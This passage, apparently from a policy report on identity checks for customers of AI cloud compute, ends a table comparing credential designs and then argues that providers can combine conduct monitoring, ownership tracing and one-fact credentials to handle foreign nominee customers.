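| One-fact credential | All 604,000 who claim to be American, or 72,200 if the provider uses it only for step-up checks | A status and perhaps a pseudonym | Those who cannot obtain a genuine credential or find someone who will use one for them |

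None of these designs stops a nominee by itself, but a provider can combine them because they apply to different customers. It could monitor conduct on ordinary servers, trace the owners of companies that rent large numbers of AI chips, and accept a credential that proves only one fact from individuals whose details conflict. Most Americans would never have to prove anything, but the department would have to accept that some foreign customers on small servers would remain unidentified until they did something suspicious.
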